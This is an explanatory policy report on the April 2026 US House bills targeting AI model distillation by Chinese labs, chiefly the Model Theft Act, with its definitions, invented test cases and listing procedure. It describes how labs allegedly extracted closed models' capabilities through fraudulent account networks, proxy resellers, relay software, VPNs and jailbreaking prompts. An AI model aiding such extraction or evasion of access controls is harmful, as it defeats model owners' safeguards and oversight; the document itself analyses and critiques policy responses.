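# The April 2026 House bills on Chinese AI and chip technology: the Model Theft Act, the MATCH Act and the export-control package

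## What the House committee approved in the week of the White House memo

On 22 April 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 22 measures. Nearly all concern export controls, the rules on which American goods and technology may go abroad and to whom, and most target China. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283, or Model Theft Act) would require the government to identify foreign firms that copy the abilities of privately held American AI models and publish their names, and would let the president freeze their property. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (H.R. 8170, or MATCH Act) would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. The other measures range from higher fines for exporters who break the rules to a report on threats to the Baltic states.

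The next day the White House released a memorandum in which Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. The bill addresses the same conduct, but it had been introduced a week earlier and was not a response to the memo. Both followed repeated complaints from American AI companies, which had been telling Congress and the public since February that Chinese labs were training on their models' answers.

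### Distillation and the companies' complaints

The technique at issue is distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer asks a strong model (the "teacher") many questions, records the answers, and trains a weaker model (the "student") to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Distillation can therefore copy some of the abilities of a closed model, whose weights are private and which others can use only through interfaces its owner controls. It also saves the student's developer money, because someone else has already paid for the research and computing.

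Distillation is legitimate in itself. AI labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pointed out in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is over labs that distil other companies' models without permission, often through false accounts. Companies can build on open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published, without needing false accounts, and American firms do so with Chinese models. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) gives the example of Anysphere, the San Francisco startup behind the coding tool Cursor, which acknowledged basing its latest product on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

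Suspicion of Chinese labs goes back at least to 2024. That year, according to the law and policy site Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly tied to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI startup, extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. When DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House's select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and reporting "new, obfuscated methods" for getting round its defences, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

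Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the firm that American politicians name most often, therefore accounted for about 1 per cent of the total. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. DeepSeek asked Claude in some prompts to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, and such text is unusually useful for training a model to reason.

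Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the labs got in through commercial proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell the access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. A single prompt in such a campaign can look like an office worker's request for help with data. The campaign becomes recognizable when hundreds of coordinated accounts send slight variations of the same request tens of thousands of times. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told O'Brien that separating this traffic from legitimate use would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack."

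Google's evidence that Chinese firms were responsible is thinner. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models, apparently meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and said that its systems had caught the attempt as it happened. But Google declined to name suspects and thought that such attempts came largely from private firms and researchers around the world, according to Newser's *What Happens When You Ask a Chatbot to Reveal Itself?* Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony for a hearing of the select committee on 16 April, listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms, which goes further than Google did, at least about the Gemini campaign.

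The accusations have grown since the committee voted. In June 2026 Anthropic alleged in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, was behind 28.8 million exchanges through some 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September Anthropic had raised the figure to more than 151 million, for May to July. The two periods overlap, but the later one includes all of July. At the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a few extra weeks would explain much of the difference.

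That September figure comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven China-based labs. Besides Alibaba's exchanges, Anthropic counted over 23 million by Moonshot AI, 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July, 3.4 million by Zhipu (which trades abroad as Z.ai) and 400,000 by Xiaomi. It also described campaigns by SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no counts for them. The five counts add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total. They cover periods from two weeks to three months, so the sum is a rough minimum and doesn't measure how fast the practice has grown.

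On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the charge themselves, in a joint advisory against six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that these firms had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quoted the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy.

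That last claim is the hardest for outsiders to judge. Anthropic says it ties traffic to a lab by matching internet addresses and request data, and that in some cases other companies have seen the same actors on their own systems. But its counts come from its own logs, and they measure how much the labs took, not how much their models improved. In the spring, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supported strong action against the labs but conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one of them. The Model Theft Act would give the executive branch the job of settling that question, among other tasks.

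### From 15 to 24 April

The House select committee on China, which received OpenAI's letter, can investigate and recommend but cannot send bills to the House floor. In the week before the markup, it published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, a report on the legal and illegal means by which China builds up its chip and AI industries. In examining the trade in access to American models, the investigators found open-source "relay" programs that intercept requests and reroute them to those models. They also examined two public code repositories that other users had copied and modified about 11,000 times. Vendors on the shopping site Taobao openly sold access to Claude, with top listings showing 50,000 transactions. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* includes these details and quotes Xiao Qian, a Chinese scholar at the Centre of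 International Security and Strategy, who saw in the report a "hardening view in Washington" that would shape policy whether or not anyone fully substantiated it.

The report called for heavier civil and criminal penalties and for Congress to pass the MATCH Act. At almost the same time, on 15 April, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283, a bill on model theft. John Moolenaar, the select committee's chairman, was an original cosponsor. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April.

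Kratsios's memo, NSTM-4 (National Security and Technology Memorandum), followed on 23 April. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent it to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Moolenaar welcomed it the same day, saying it "complements the work my colleagues and I are doing in Congress" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, 2026).

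Kratsios alleged that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaking, which means wording prompts so that a model ignores its restrictions. He granted that a distilled model does not fully match the original. It can come close on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, he argued, and its makers can strip out the security measures on the way. He named no company, as Defense One (2026) noted. He then committed the government to four things, which Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) sets out:

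- to share information with American AI companies about the actors and their tactics;
- to help those companies coordinate their defences with one another;
- to work with industry on best practices for spotting and stopping industrial-scale distillation;
- to explore measures that would hold the foreign actors accountable.

Only the fourth applies to the people accused, and "explore" is a weak commitment. Just Security interpreted the vagueness as a deliberate way to keep room to bargain, but acknowledged that neither the memo nor the bill had yet imposed consequences on anyone. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* was more critical and called for specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

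Beijing rejected the accusation. Liu Pengyu, spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, objected to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." and said that China attached great importance to protecting intellectual property. On 24 April the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the claims groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry. In O'Brien's report, neither spokesman addressed the accounts, the proxy services or the companies that Anthropic had named.

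Also on 24 April, the State Department sent a cable to its diplomatic and consular posts around the world. Its stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up", according to Satter (2026) of Reuters, which had seen the cable. The Nightly's *US issues global warning over allegations China is stealing intellectual property* reported that the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the three firms from Anthropic's February statement, and referred to a separate message for Beijing. The administration's public accusation about a day earlier had named no one.

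The administration was more cautious on trade. Trump planned a state visit to Beijing in mid-May, and Chan suggested to O'Brien that the president might want to avoid friction with China beforehand. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that the administration had so far held back from significant new curbs on technology for China, and that the House measures were likely to draw objections from both the White House and industry. The White House memo, though strongly worded, imposed no restrictions, so it was consistent with this reluctance to limit exports.

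### The agency, the law and the list

Most of the 22 measures would change the US export-control system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on goods and technology with both civil and military uses, including advanced chips. It writes the rules, decides on licence applications with other departments, and investigates violations.

BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). For most of the two decades before that, the office worked under emergency powers that presidents renewed each year, because Congress had let the previous export law lapse. Ten of the 22 measures have official titles that begin "To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018".

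The Entity List is the BIS register of foreign companies, institutions and people to whom nobody may send US-controlled items without a licence. The End-User Review Committee, which includes several departments, votes on additions and removals. A listing can cut a firm off from American supplies, but it doesn't freeze the firm's bank accounts or other property. That requires blocking sanctions under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

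At a markup, a committee debates a bill, amends it and votes on it. If the bill wins that vote, the committee has "ordered it reported", meaning that the full House may consider it but does not have to. The House and Senate must then pass the bill in the same words, and the president must sign it. The Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, which is why Anthropic addressed its June letter there. Members can also speed up the process by adding a bill to a larger one that Congress is sure to pass, usually the annual defence bill.

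### The 22 measures

Anthropic had argued in February that model theft and chipmaking tools, both on the committee's agenda, are connected. Distilling a model at scale takes advanced chips, the company reasoned, so a lab short of chips can do less of it. It also argued that if Chinese labs owe much of their rapid progress to American models, that progress does not prove that chip controls have failed. Anthropic has long supported export controls, so the argument supports its existing position. The first point is sound as far as it goes, since training a student model does use chips. The second depends on how much distillation contributed to Chinese labs' progress, which is unsettled.

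The table lists the measures in the order the committee took them up. Bill numbers, sponsors and votes come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

| Bill | Sponsor | Purpose | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8202 | Mackenzie | Ten-year limit for bringing export-violation cases | 44–0 |
| H.R. 7962 | McCormick | Review of how agencies settle licensing disputes | 44–0 |
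| H.R. 8169 | Wagner | Faster decisions on Entity List changes | 44–0 |
| H.R. 4505 | Kamlager-Dove | More BIS export control officers abroad | 41–3 |
| H.R. 7003 | Shreve | Power for BIS to appoint highly qualified experts | 42–2 |
| H.R. 5853 | Self | Higher civil penalties | 44–0 |
| H.R. 8288 | Amo | Help with complying with ECRA | 39–5 |
| H.R. 6331 | Miller | Changes to definitions in ECRA | 44–0 |
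| H.R. 8285 | Issa | Market review of certain licence applications | 44–0 |
| H.R. 4920 | Crow | New computer systems for BIS | 39–5 |
| H.R. 6624 | Davidson | Limits on exporting synthetic-biology know-how and data | 30–14 |
| H.R. 6996 | Fine | Promotion of US AI exports | 37–7 |
| H.R. 5543 | Bell | Report on threats to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 41–3 |
| H.R. 6058 | Huizenga | Multilateral coordination on chip supply chains | 44–0 |
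| H.R. 8320 | Johnson | Added duties for the US cyber ambassador | 41–2 |
| H.R. 6322 | Kean | Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | 43–1 |
| H.R. 8283 | Huizenga | Model Theft Act | 43–0 |
| H.R. 8284 | McCaul | Administration of export licences | 43–1 |
| H.R. 8287 | Stanton | Report on how US chip controls affect China | 43–0 |
| H.R. 8036 | Baird | Right of other departments to propose export rules; study of China's military-civil fusion | 25–19 |
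| H.R. 8170 | Baumgartner | MATCH Act (chipmaking tools) | 36–8 |
| H.R. 8289 | Meeks | Faster handling of licence applications | 44–0 |

Two of these are not export-control bills. H.R. 5543 calls for a State Department report on the Baltic states, and H.R. 8320 concerns American cyber diplomacy before international conferences. The committee had planned to take up another bill unrelated to export controls, H.R. 8321, on space exploration and the Artemis Accords. It appears in the notice reproduced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Markup of Various Measures* (2026), but is not among the 22 bills that members approved.

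The committee approved ten measures with no votes against. Both parties contributed to the package, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, sponsored H.R. 8289. Members amended 13 of the bills before approving them, including the Model Theft Act, so the text of a bill as introduced may not match what the committee passed.

H.R. 8036, which would let the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy submit proposed rules to the Export Administration Review Board, a senior interagency body, passed by the narrowest margin of any bill, 25 to 19. The committee rejected an amendment by Representative Stanton to his own bill, H.R. 8287, by the same margin. The official summary gives totals without names, but two splits of that size in one sitting look like party-line votes. Fourteen members voted against Davidson's synthetic-biology bill, H.R. 6624, and eight voted against the MATCH Act.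 Bloomberg Law reported on the night of the vote that companies had already raised concerns about the MATCH Act's new limits on shipments of chip tools.

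## What the Model Theft Act counts as an attack, and whom it covers

The definitions in Section 3 of the U.S. House's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) determine which foreign firms could be placed on its public list of attackers or face sanctions. The committee barely changed them in April. The U.S. House's *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), which Huizenga offered and members adopted, moved duties from the Secretary of State to the Secretary of Commerce but did not change the definition of an attack. In June, Huizenga kept the same wording in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which proposed adding the Act to the annual defence bill.

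In August, Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced a Senate counterpart, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. Its definitions are nearly identical, and several of the differences clarify ambiguous wording in the House bill.

### Which models the Act protects

The Act defines a "closed-source" model by three characteristics. The owner keeps private the key technical information needed to rebuild it, such as the weights. Terms of service or a contract govern its use. Outsiders reach it through an interface the owner controls, and they cannot download, change or host it themselves unless the owner specifically allows that.

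The allowance for hosting matters because cloud companies also run the labs' models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, not Anthropic, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Claude still counts as closed because Anthropic has authorized the arrangement.

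Open-weight models fall outside the definition. Closed models that belong to foreign companies are not protected either, because the Act's "owner" must be a United States person. An owner who did not build the model can still qualify by holding intellectual-property or contract rights strong enough to control other people's access. A model that a lab uses only internally may also fall outside the definition, because outsiders have no terms to accept and no interface to use.

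### What makes extraction an attack

A model extraction attack is the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. It must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- it gets round the owner's access controls (technical, contractual or other), identity checks or geographic limits;
- it relies on fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials;
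- it breaks terms of use that specifically forbid using the model's outputs or interactions to replicate, develop, train or improve another model.

The bill sets no minimum number of queries. Kratsios's memo condemned "industrial-scale" campaigns, but a few hundred queries could count as an attack under the bill. The new model also doesn't have to compete with the original or come close to its abilities.

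A model's owner can see a customer's prompts but usually not what the customer does with the answers. The bill therefore lets officials infer the customer's purpose from the "totality of circumstances". Its four examples of evidence are the volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of queries; a concentration of queries on particular capabilities; the coordinated use of several accounts; and activity that tracks another model's development timeline. CNAS recounts an example of suspicious timing from Anthropic's account of MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

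Such signs can be persuasive together, but any one of them is weak evidence, because a firm that tests models for safety might also send thousands of similar prompts about one skill. The signs also indicate only the purpose of the querying, so officials would still need evidence that it met one of the three conditions.

The definition excludes training that complies with the owner's terms, falls within an exception the owner permits, or has the owner's express authorization. For example, OpenAI sells business customers tools for training custom models on its models' outputs. Using those tools as intended is not an attack, though OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of abusing the same technique.

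The bill's opening findings, a "sense of Congress" that states an opinion and creates no duties, describe something different from this test. They warn of foreigners acquiring capabilities "such as model weights, model architectures, and other technical characteristics" through extraction attacks. But Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that a model remains a black box to someone who can only query it.

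All three conditions in the operative definition apply to "such querying". An employee who copied a model's weights onto a drive would have done what the findings describe, but would probably fall outside the definition because they queried nothing. The U.S. Senate bill uses "such extraction" instead, which fits a theft of weights better. The gap in the House version is less important because trade-secret law already covers people who steal confidential technical information, but a foreign lab could still build on stolen weights without qualifying for the Act's list of attackers.

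### Whom the Act could reach

The Act's "countries of concern" are China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia. The Secretary of Commerce could add others, but only from Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under American arms embargoes, as it stood on 1 January 2026. That list includes Iran and North Korea but not Singapore. The secretary would have to base the choice on the Act's assessment of attacks and publish a notice.

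A foreign person or firm can become an "entity of concern" in any of three ways. The first is to be located or headquartered in a country of concern, or to have an ultimate parent company headquartered there. The second is to operate under the direction of such an entity. The third is to carry out or attempt a model extraction attack on an American-owned closed model, and this applies to any foreign person, wherever that person is based.

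Every company located in China is an entity of concern, even if its business has nothing to do with AI. The label carries no penalty unless the government also connects the company to an attack or to a trade in accounts. A company elsewhere with no Chinese ties, such as one in Toronto, also becomes an entity of concern if it commits an attack.

Early descriptions of the bill tended to leave out the conduct route. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) described a draft directed at entities in China and Russia, and CNAS likewise described an entity of concern as one linked to a country of concern. One reason to include the conduct route is that officials may be able to prove what an intermediary did long before they can prove who it was working for. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the American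 Enterprise Institute expects determined labs to pass their queries through intermediaries or data-labelling firms in third countries.

The House bill defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a United States person, but it does not define a United States person. The Senate bill's definition includes citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under American law and anyone located in the United States. Under that definition, a Chinese doctoral student in Boston and a Chinese lab's Delaware subsidiary are both United States persons, although the bill could still apply to the subsidiary's parent company in China. It is unclear whether the student or the subsidiary would be a United States person under the House bill.

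The Act also covers any "fraudulent account network provider", meaning a foreign entity that knowingly and intentionally supplies accounts that let entities of concern use closed models the owner's location rules would otherwise deny them. Supplying includes creating, maintaining, selling or brokering the accounts, and the accounts need not be used for distillation. A programmer in Shanghai is an entity of concern by location, so a foreign reseller that knowingly sells that programmer a Claude login fits the definition. The account trade is large. According to CNAS, such resellers serve Chinese developers and researchers of all kinds, and one of them, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses.

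The Act covers independent resellers outside mainland China unevenly. Remler and Hayum scanned the internet for common account-sharing software and found disproportionate numbers of installations in Hong Kong and Singapore. A reseller in Hong Kong is an entity of concern because of its location, but one in Singapore is not if it takes no orders from China and extracts nothing itself. The Act's first assessment would cover only account providers that are also entities of concern, so it would leave out that Singaporean reseller. The later routine assessments have no such limit.

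The Model Theft Act makes an exception for services that help people reach the open internet. A virtual private network, or VPN, can make a user in Beijing appear to be in Tokyo, which helps the user read banned news but also gets past an AI company's location check. Under the exception, a business that creates or transmits location information so that people in countries of concern can go online for free expression does not become a fraudulent account network provider "on the basis of this activity alone". A VPN company that also sold Claude accounts could lose that protection. A lab that used a VPN to extract a model's capabilities could not claim the exception, because it applies only to account providers.

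### Three invented cases

Suppose a Shanghai lab buys 400 accounts for an American company's closed model from a Hong Kong reseller. The accounts use false names and false addresses in countries where the company offers the model. Over six weeks the lab sends the model two million programming questions, and soon afterwards it releases a coding model trained on the answers.

The lab is an entity of concern because of its location, and it met all three conditions by evading geographic limits, using misrepresented credentials and breaking a ban on training. The coordinated accounts, the focus on programming and the release date are all evidence of its purpose. The reseller is a fraudulent account network provider if it knew it was helping customers in China evade the location rules, even if it did not know what they were building.

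Real accusations resemble this case, including the federal findings that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited in a November report with the select committee on China. Such conduct would still count as an attack if Congress deleted the condition about terms of service.

Suppose researchers at a Danish university open one account in the university's name, in a country where the company offers its service, and pay the normal price. They ask 20,000 questions in Danish, use the answers to train a small model for schools, and publish it for free. The company's terms forbid using outputs to train any other model.

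The researchers broke a term that specifically forbids training, which is enough to count as an attack even though they lied to nobody and evaded no location check. The attack makes the university an entity of concern, although Denmark is an American ally and the project has no connection with China. Whether the university can avoid this status depends largely on the company, which could give permission. If the terms banned only the training of competing models, the researchers could also argue that a free model for Danish schools does not compete.

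Finally, an American-owned start-up in Texas does exactly what the Danish researchers did. Its querying meets the Act's definition of an attack, which doesn't mention nationality. But the start-up is not a foreign person, so it can't be an entity of concern, and the Act would not cover it even if it had opened thousands of fake accounts. The model's owner could close the start-up's account or sue it for breach of contract.

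The House bill carelessly refers to "any foreign person or entity", which leaves a little room to argue that "foreign" describes only the person. The stated aim of stopping foreign adversaries counts against that reading, and the U.S. Senate bill avoids this ambiguity by writing "any foreign person" and defining a person as an individual or an entity.

American companies also distil one another's models. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk, testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". One defence of treating foreigners differently is that American courts can hold American firms to account. Fedasiuk contrasts Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, with Moonshot AI, which no court will force to pay for copying Claude. That is a good reason to treat the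 Shanghai lab differently from the Texan start-up, but it doesn't apply well to the Danish university, which has every reason to respond to a legal claim.

### The dispute over terms of service

The Danish case depends on terms that a private company wrote and can change at any time. By adding a sentence to its terms, an American AI company could expose a foreign customer to government sanctions for ordinary research.

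Michelle Lopes Maldonado objects to this in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (2026), published by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. Maldonado supports the bill but argues that terms of service differ between companies, change often and forbid much that poses little security risk. Maldonado proposes instead to require intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract capabilities, and wants explicit safe harbours for open-source development, academic research and security testing.

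Sokhansanj objects that if every breach of terms counts as theft, the idea "has no limiting principle". American computer-crime law is narrower. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but not people who misuse information they are already allowed to see. Since that decision, a breach of terms has generally not been enough to violate the Act. Using false credentials can still violate it. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's details to get protected records from a public website. Under these precedents, the Shanghai lab would face some legal risk under existing law, and the Danish university very little. Fedasiuk would draw a similar line, imposing sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not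 for distillation itself.

Critics can overstate how much power the companies would get. A company could not classify rude prompts as an attack, because the customer must have broken a term that specifically forbids training another model and must have extracted capabilities for that purpose. Federal officials, not the company, would decide whom to identify. But deleting the terms-of-service condition might not stop a breach of those terms from counting as an attack, because the condition about evading access controls also covers "contractual" controls, and a company could argue that a ban on training is one of those.

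FDD Action, a foreign-policy advocacy group, endorsed the bill in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), partly on the ground that it separates authorized distillation from theft and so protects legitimate research. Connor Pfeiffer, the group's senior director of government relations, described the aim as stopping China from "stealing its way to AI dominance". The exclusion protects researchers who have the owner's consent, but not the Danish team, whose work is legitimate by most academic standards but unauthorized.

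IAPS offers a more practical defence. It argues that the accused Chinese firms presumably knew they were breaking the terms and did so anyway, which suggests that the terms need government penalties behind them. Some extraction may also involve no deception by the lab. CNAS explains that routing services such as OpenRouter give customers access to many companies' models through one connection, and can present their own credentials to the model's host in place of the customer's. A Chinese lab that used such a service under its real name might forge nothing, and if the service were open to it, the ban on training might be the only rule it broke.

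So there is a case for keeping the condition and narrowing the rest of the definition. Remler and Hayum, who urge Congress to pass the bill, use a narrower definition that covers only extraction "at scale" through unauthorized access, and only when it is done to develop models for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction or direction. They require scale to exclude minor violations. Their definition would cover the lab behind the routing service but not the Danish university. However, officials would have to prove the link to an adversary, which is hard with a front company. The scale requirement could also exclude small campaigns, which can matter, as DeepSeek's relatively few but valuable exchanges with Claude suggest.

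Researchers have some reason to worry about being labeled attackers. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* reports that Google has already applied the term "model extraction attacks" to some researchers' activity. The bill makes the assessment compulsory, and the list is meant to show those it identifies as recent attackers, so a Danish university would be relying on officials to overlook it. A president seems very unlikely to freeze the university's assets, and the bill would not require it.

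IAPS also wants Congress to deem identified attackers to have engaged in activity connected to "the significant theft of trade secrets", which would help make sanctions possible under another law. Sokhansanj doubts that distillation fits trade-secret law at all, because any customer can obtain ordinary outputs. If Congress adopted the IAPS proposal and left the definition unchanged, the Danish researchers' breach of a user agreement could put them in the same legal category as thieves of trade secrets.

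## How the Act would identify and name attackers

Section 4 of the Model Theft Act sets out how the government would decide which foreign firms have carried out extraction attacks and publish their names. The Secretary of Commerce would lead the work, in coordination with the agencies on the Operating Committee for Export Policy. That committee, which includes Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, normally settles disputes between departments over export licences. The deadlines below come from the U.S. House amendment of June 2026, in which Huizenga reproduced the section as the Foreign Affairs Committee had revised it.

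| When | What Commerce would have to do |
|---|---|
| Within 180 days of enactment | Complete an assessment of who has carried out attacks and who supplies fraudulent accounts |
| Within 210 days of enactment | Report the findings to Congress and publish guidance on best practices |
| Every year for three years | Send Congress an updated report with any newly identified firms |
| No fixed date | Open a confidential channel for companies, publish the list of attackers and carry out "routine" assessments |

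If the Act became law on 1 January 2027, the assessment would be due by 30 June and the report and guidance by 30 July.

### What the assessment must contain

Commerce would have to determine which entities of concern have carried out attacks and which are fraudulent account network providers. Entities of concern are, broadly, firms tied to China or Russia, plus any foreign firm that attacks an American model. Commerce would also have to identify the countries the attacks came from and how the attackers worked, including, where possible, the locations of the account providers' offices and data centres. Its assessment would have to count attempted attacks, evaluate the economic and security consequences of the successful ones, compare detection methods, and describe what the government is doing to help the victims.

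Commerce must also identify any government agencies or "instrumentalities" in countries of concern that gave the attackers material assistance. This is harder to prove than the allegation in September's joint advisory, which was only that the Chinese government probably knew. CNAS cites a House select committee finding that large account resellers send their traffic over the networks of two state-owned companies, China Telecom and China Unicom. The Act defines neither "instrumentality" nor "material assistance", so Commerce would have to decide whether carrying that traffic counts.

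The last required element is a diplomatic strategy for getting allies and partners to help detect and prevent attacks. Maldonado suggests working with Britain, Japan, Canada and France on common norms. Singapore may matter more, because much of the reselling software runs there. Just Security argues that the strategy should also include direct warnings to Beijing, which the Act doesn't mention.

Before finishing the assessment, Commerce would consult the companies whose models had been attacked, along with other firms, academics and industry groups. The victims could decline to take part, and Section 4 gives Commerce no power to demand their records. Usually only the companies that run the models can see the suspicious queries, so the quality of the assessment would depend heavily on their cooperation.

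### Commerce instead of State

Under the House bill as introduced, the State Department was to complete the assessment and keep the list of attackers. Commerce was to do most of the rest: consult the companies, report the findings to Congress, carry out the later assessments, run the confidential channel and write the guidance. State would therefore have relied on Commerce's consultations for its assessment and on Commerce's later work to keep its list up to date.

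On 22 April, U.S. House members adopted an amendment that replaced the State Department with the Commerce Department in nine places. Commerce would also publish the list on its website and decide whether to designate further countries of concern. A tenth change removed the words "acting through the Secretary of State" from the clause on sanctions, so the president could choose another department.

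The amendment puts evidence-gathering in the Commerce Department, which runs the Entity List, and this should make it easier to turn a finding into an export restriction. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) calls the amendment technical, and it does also simplify an awkward division of labour. State keeps a role through the Operating Committee, though Section 4 gives the committee's members no vote on who goes on the list. Oddly, Commerce would also be responsible for the diplomatic strategy, even though State runs the embassies and sent them a cable on the subject in April.

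### Who would appear on the list

The "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" would cover individuals and entities of concern that the assessments identify as "having conducted or directed model extraction attacks in the past year". In the assessments themselves, Commerce would have to identify attackers with no cut-off date, and count attacks and weigh their consequences over the previous two calendar years. A firm that stopped its attacks 18 months earlier could therefore appear in the report to Congress but not on the public list.

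This could make a large difference to the first list. Suppose again that the Act took effect on 1 January 2027 and Commerce finished its assessment on 30 June. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 would be too old to put anyone on the list. Anthropic's larger accusation against Alibaba covers May to July 2026, so only the final month would count. Firms that have continued distilling would still qualify, and a short window gives them a reason to stop. But a lab could distil heavily for a few months, release its model and no longer qualify for the list a year later.

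The text also doesn't specify whether the "past year" ends when Commerce finishes an assessment or when it publishes the list. Commerce must keep the list online "for up to 5 years", which could refer to the whole list or to each entry, and the text has no rule on when to remove a name.

Account sellers are a more serious omission. The assessment must identify them, but a reseller that supplies logins has not, in the ordinary sense, "conducted or directed" an attack. CNAS distinguishes resellers that forward their customers' requests from those that only sell credentials. Commerce could argue that the forwarders help to conduct the attack, but it would struggle to say the same of the credential sellers. The hypothetical Shanghai lab would go on the list, but its Hong Kong supplier might not.

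The report to Congress would cover account sellers. It would have to be unclassified apart from an optional annex, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish it. Congress could extend the list to account sellers by adding "or facilitated" to the list provision. The bill's next section already uses "facilitated" for account networks in its Entity List language.

### The case for a public record

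Maldonado objects that the list would probably rest on what AI companies disclose, without independent verification, and wants Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each name, even if classified sources stay secret. The Act makes such a summary less likely, because Commerce could not publish a company's confidential information without that company's permission. Section 4 also sets no standard of proof and gives a listed firm no way to contest its inclusion. Because proxy services blend their customers' traffic, the list could plausibly name the wrong firm, and that firm might never learn what the evidence was.

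Just Security is also concerned about reliance on company evidence, but sees this as a reason to support the process. The government seldom discloses the evidence behind sanctions or additions to the Entity List. The public argument over distillation had so far relied on statements by the targeted companies, which know most about the attacks but also gain commercially from action against cheaper rivals. Regular reports that applied one method to every case would give Congress findings to check and make the accusations harder for Beijing to dismiss.

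Just Security particularly hopes the assessment will show how much each Chinese lab depends on distillation. No required part of the assessment covers this directly. The closest covers economic and security consequences, and Commerce could satisfy it with an overall estimate rather than one for each lab.

Since the committee's vote, the executive branch has named firms without waiting for the Act. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The September advisory named six companies. The case no longer rests only on the accusing companies' claims. The Act would add a duty to examine all the suspects, report to Congress and revisit the subject every year.

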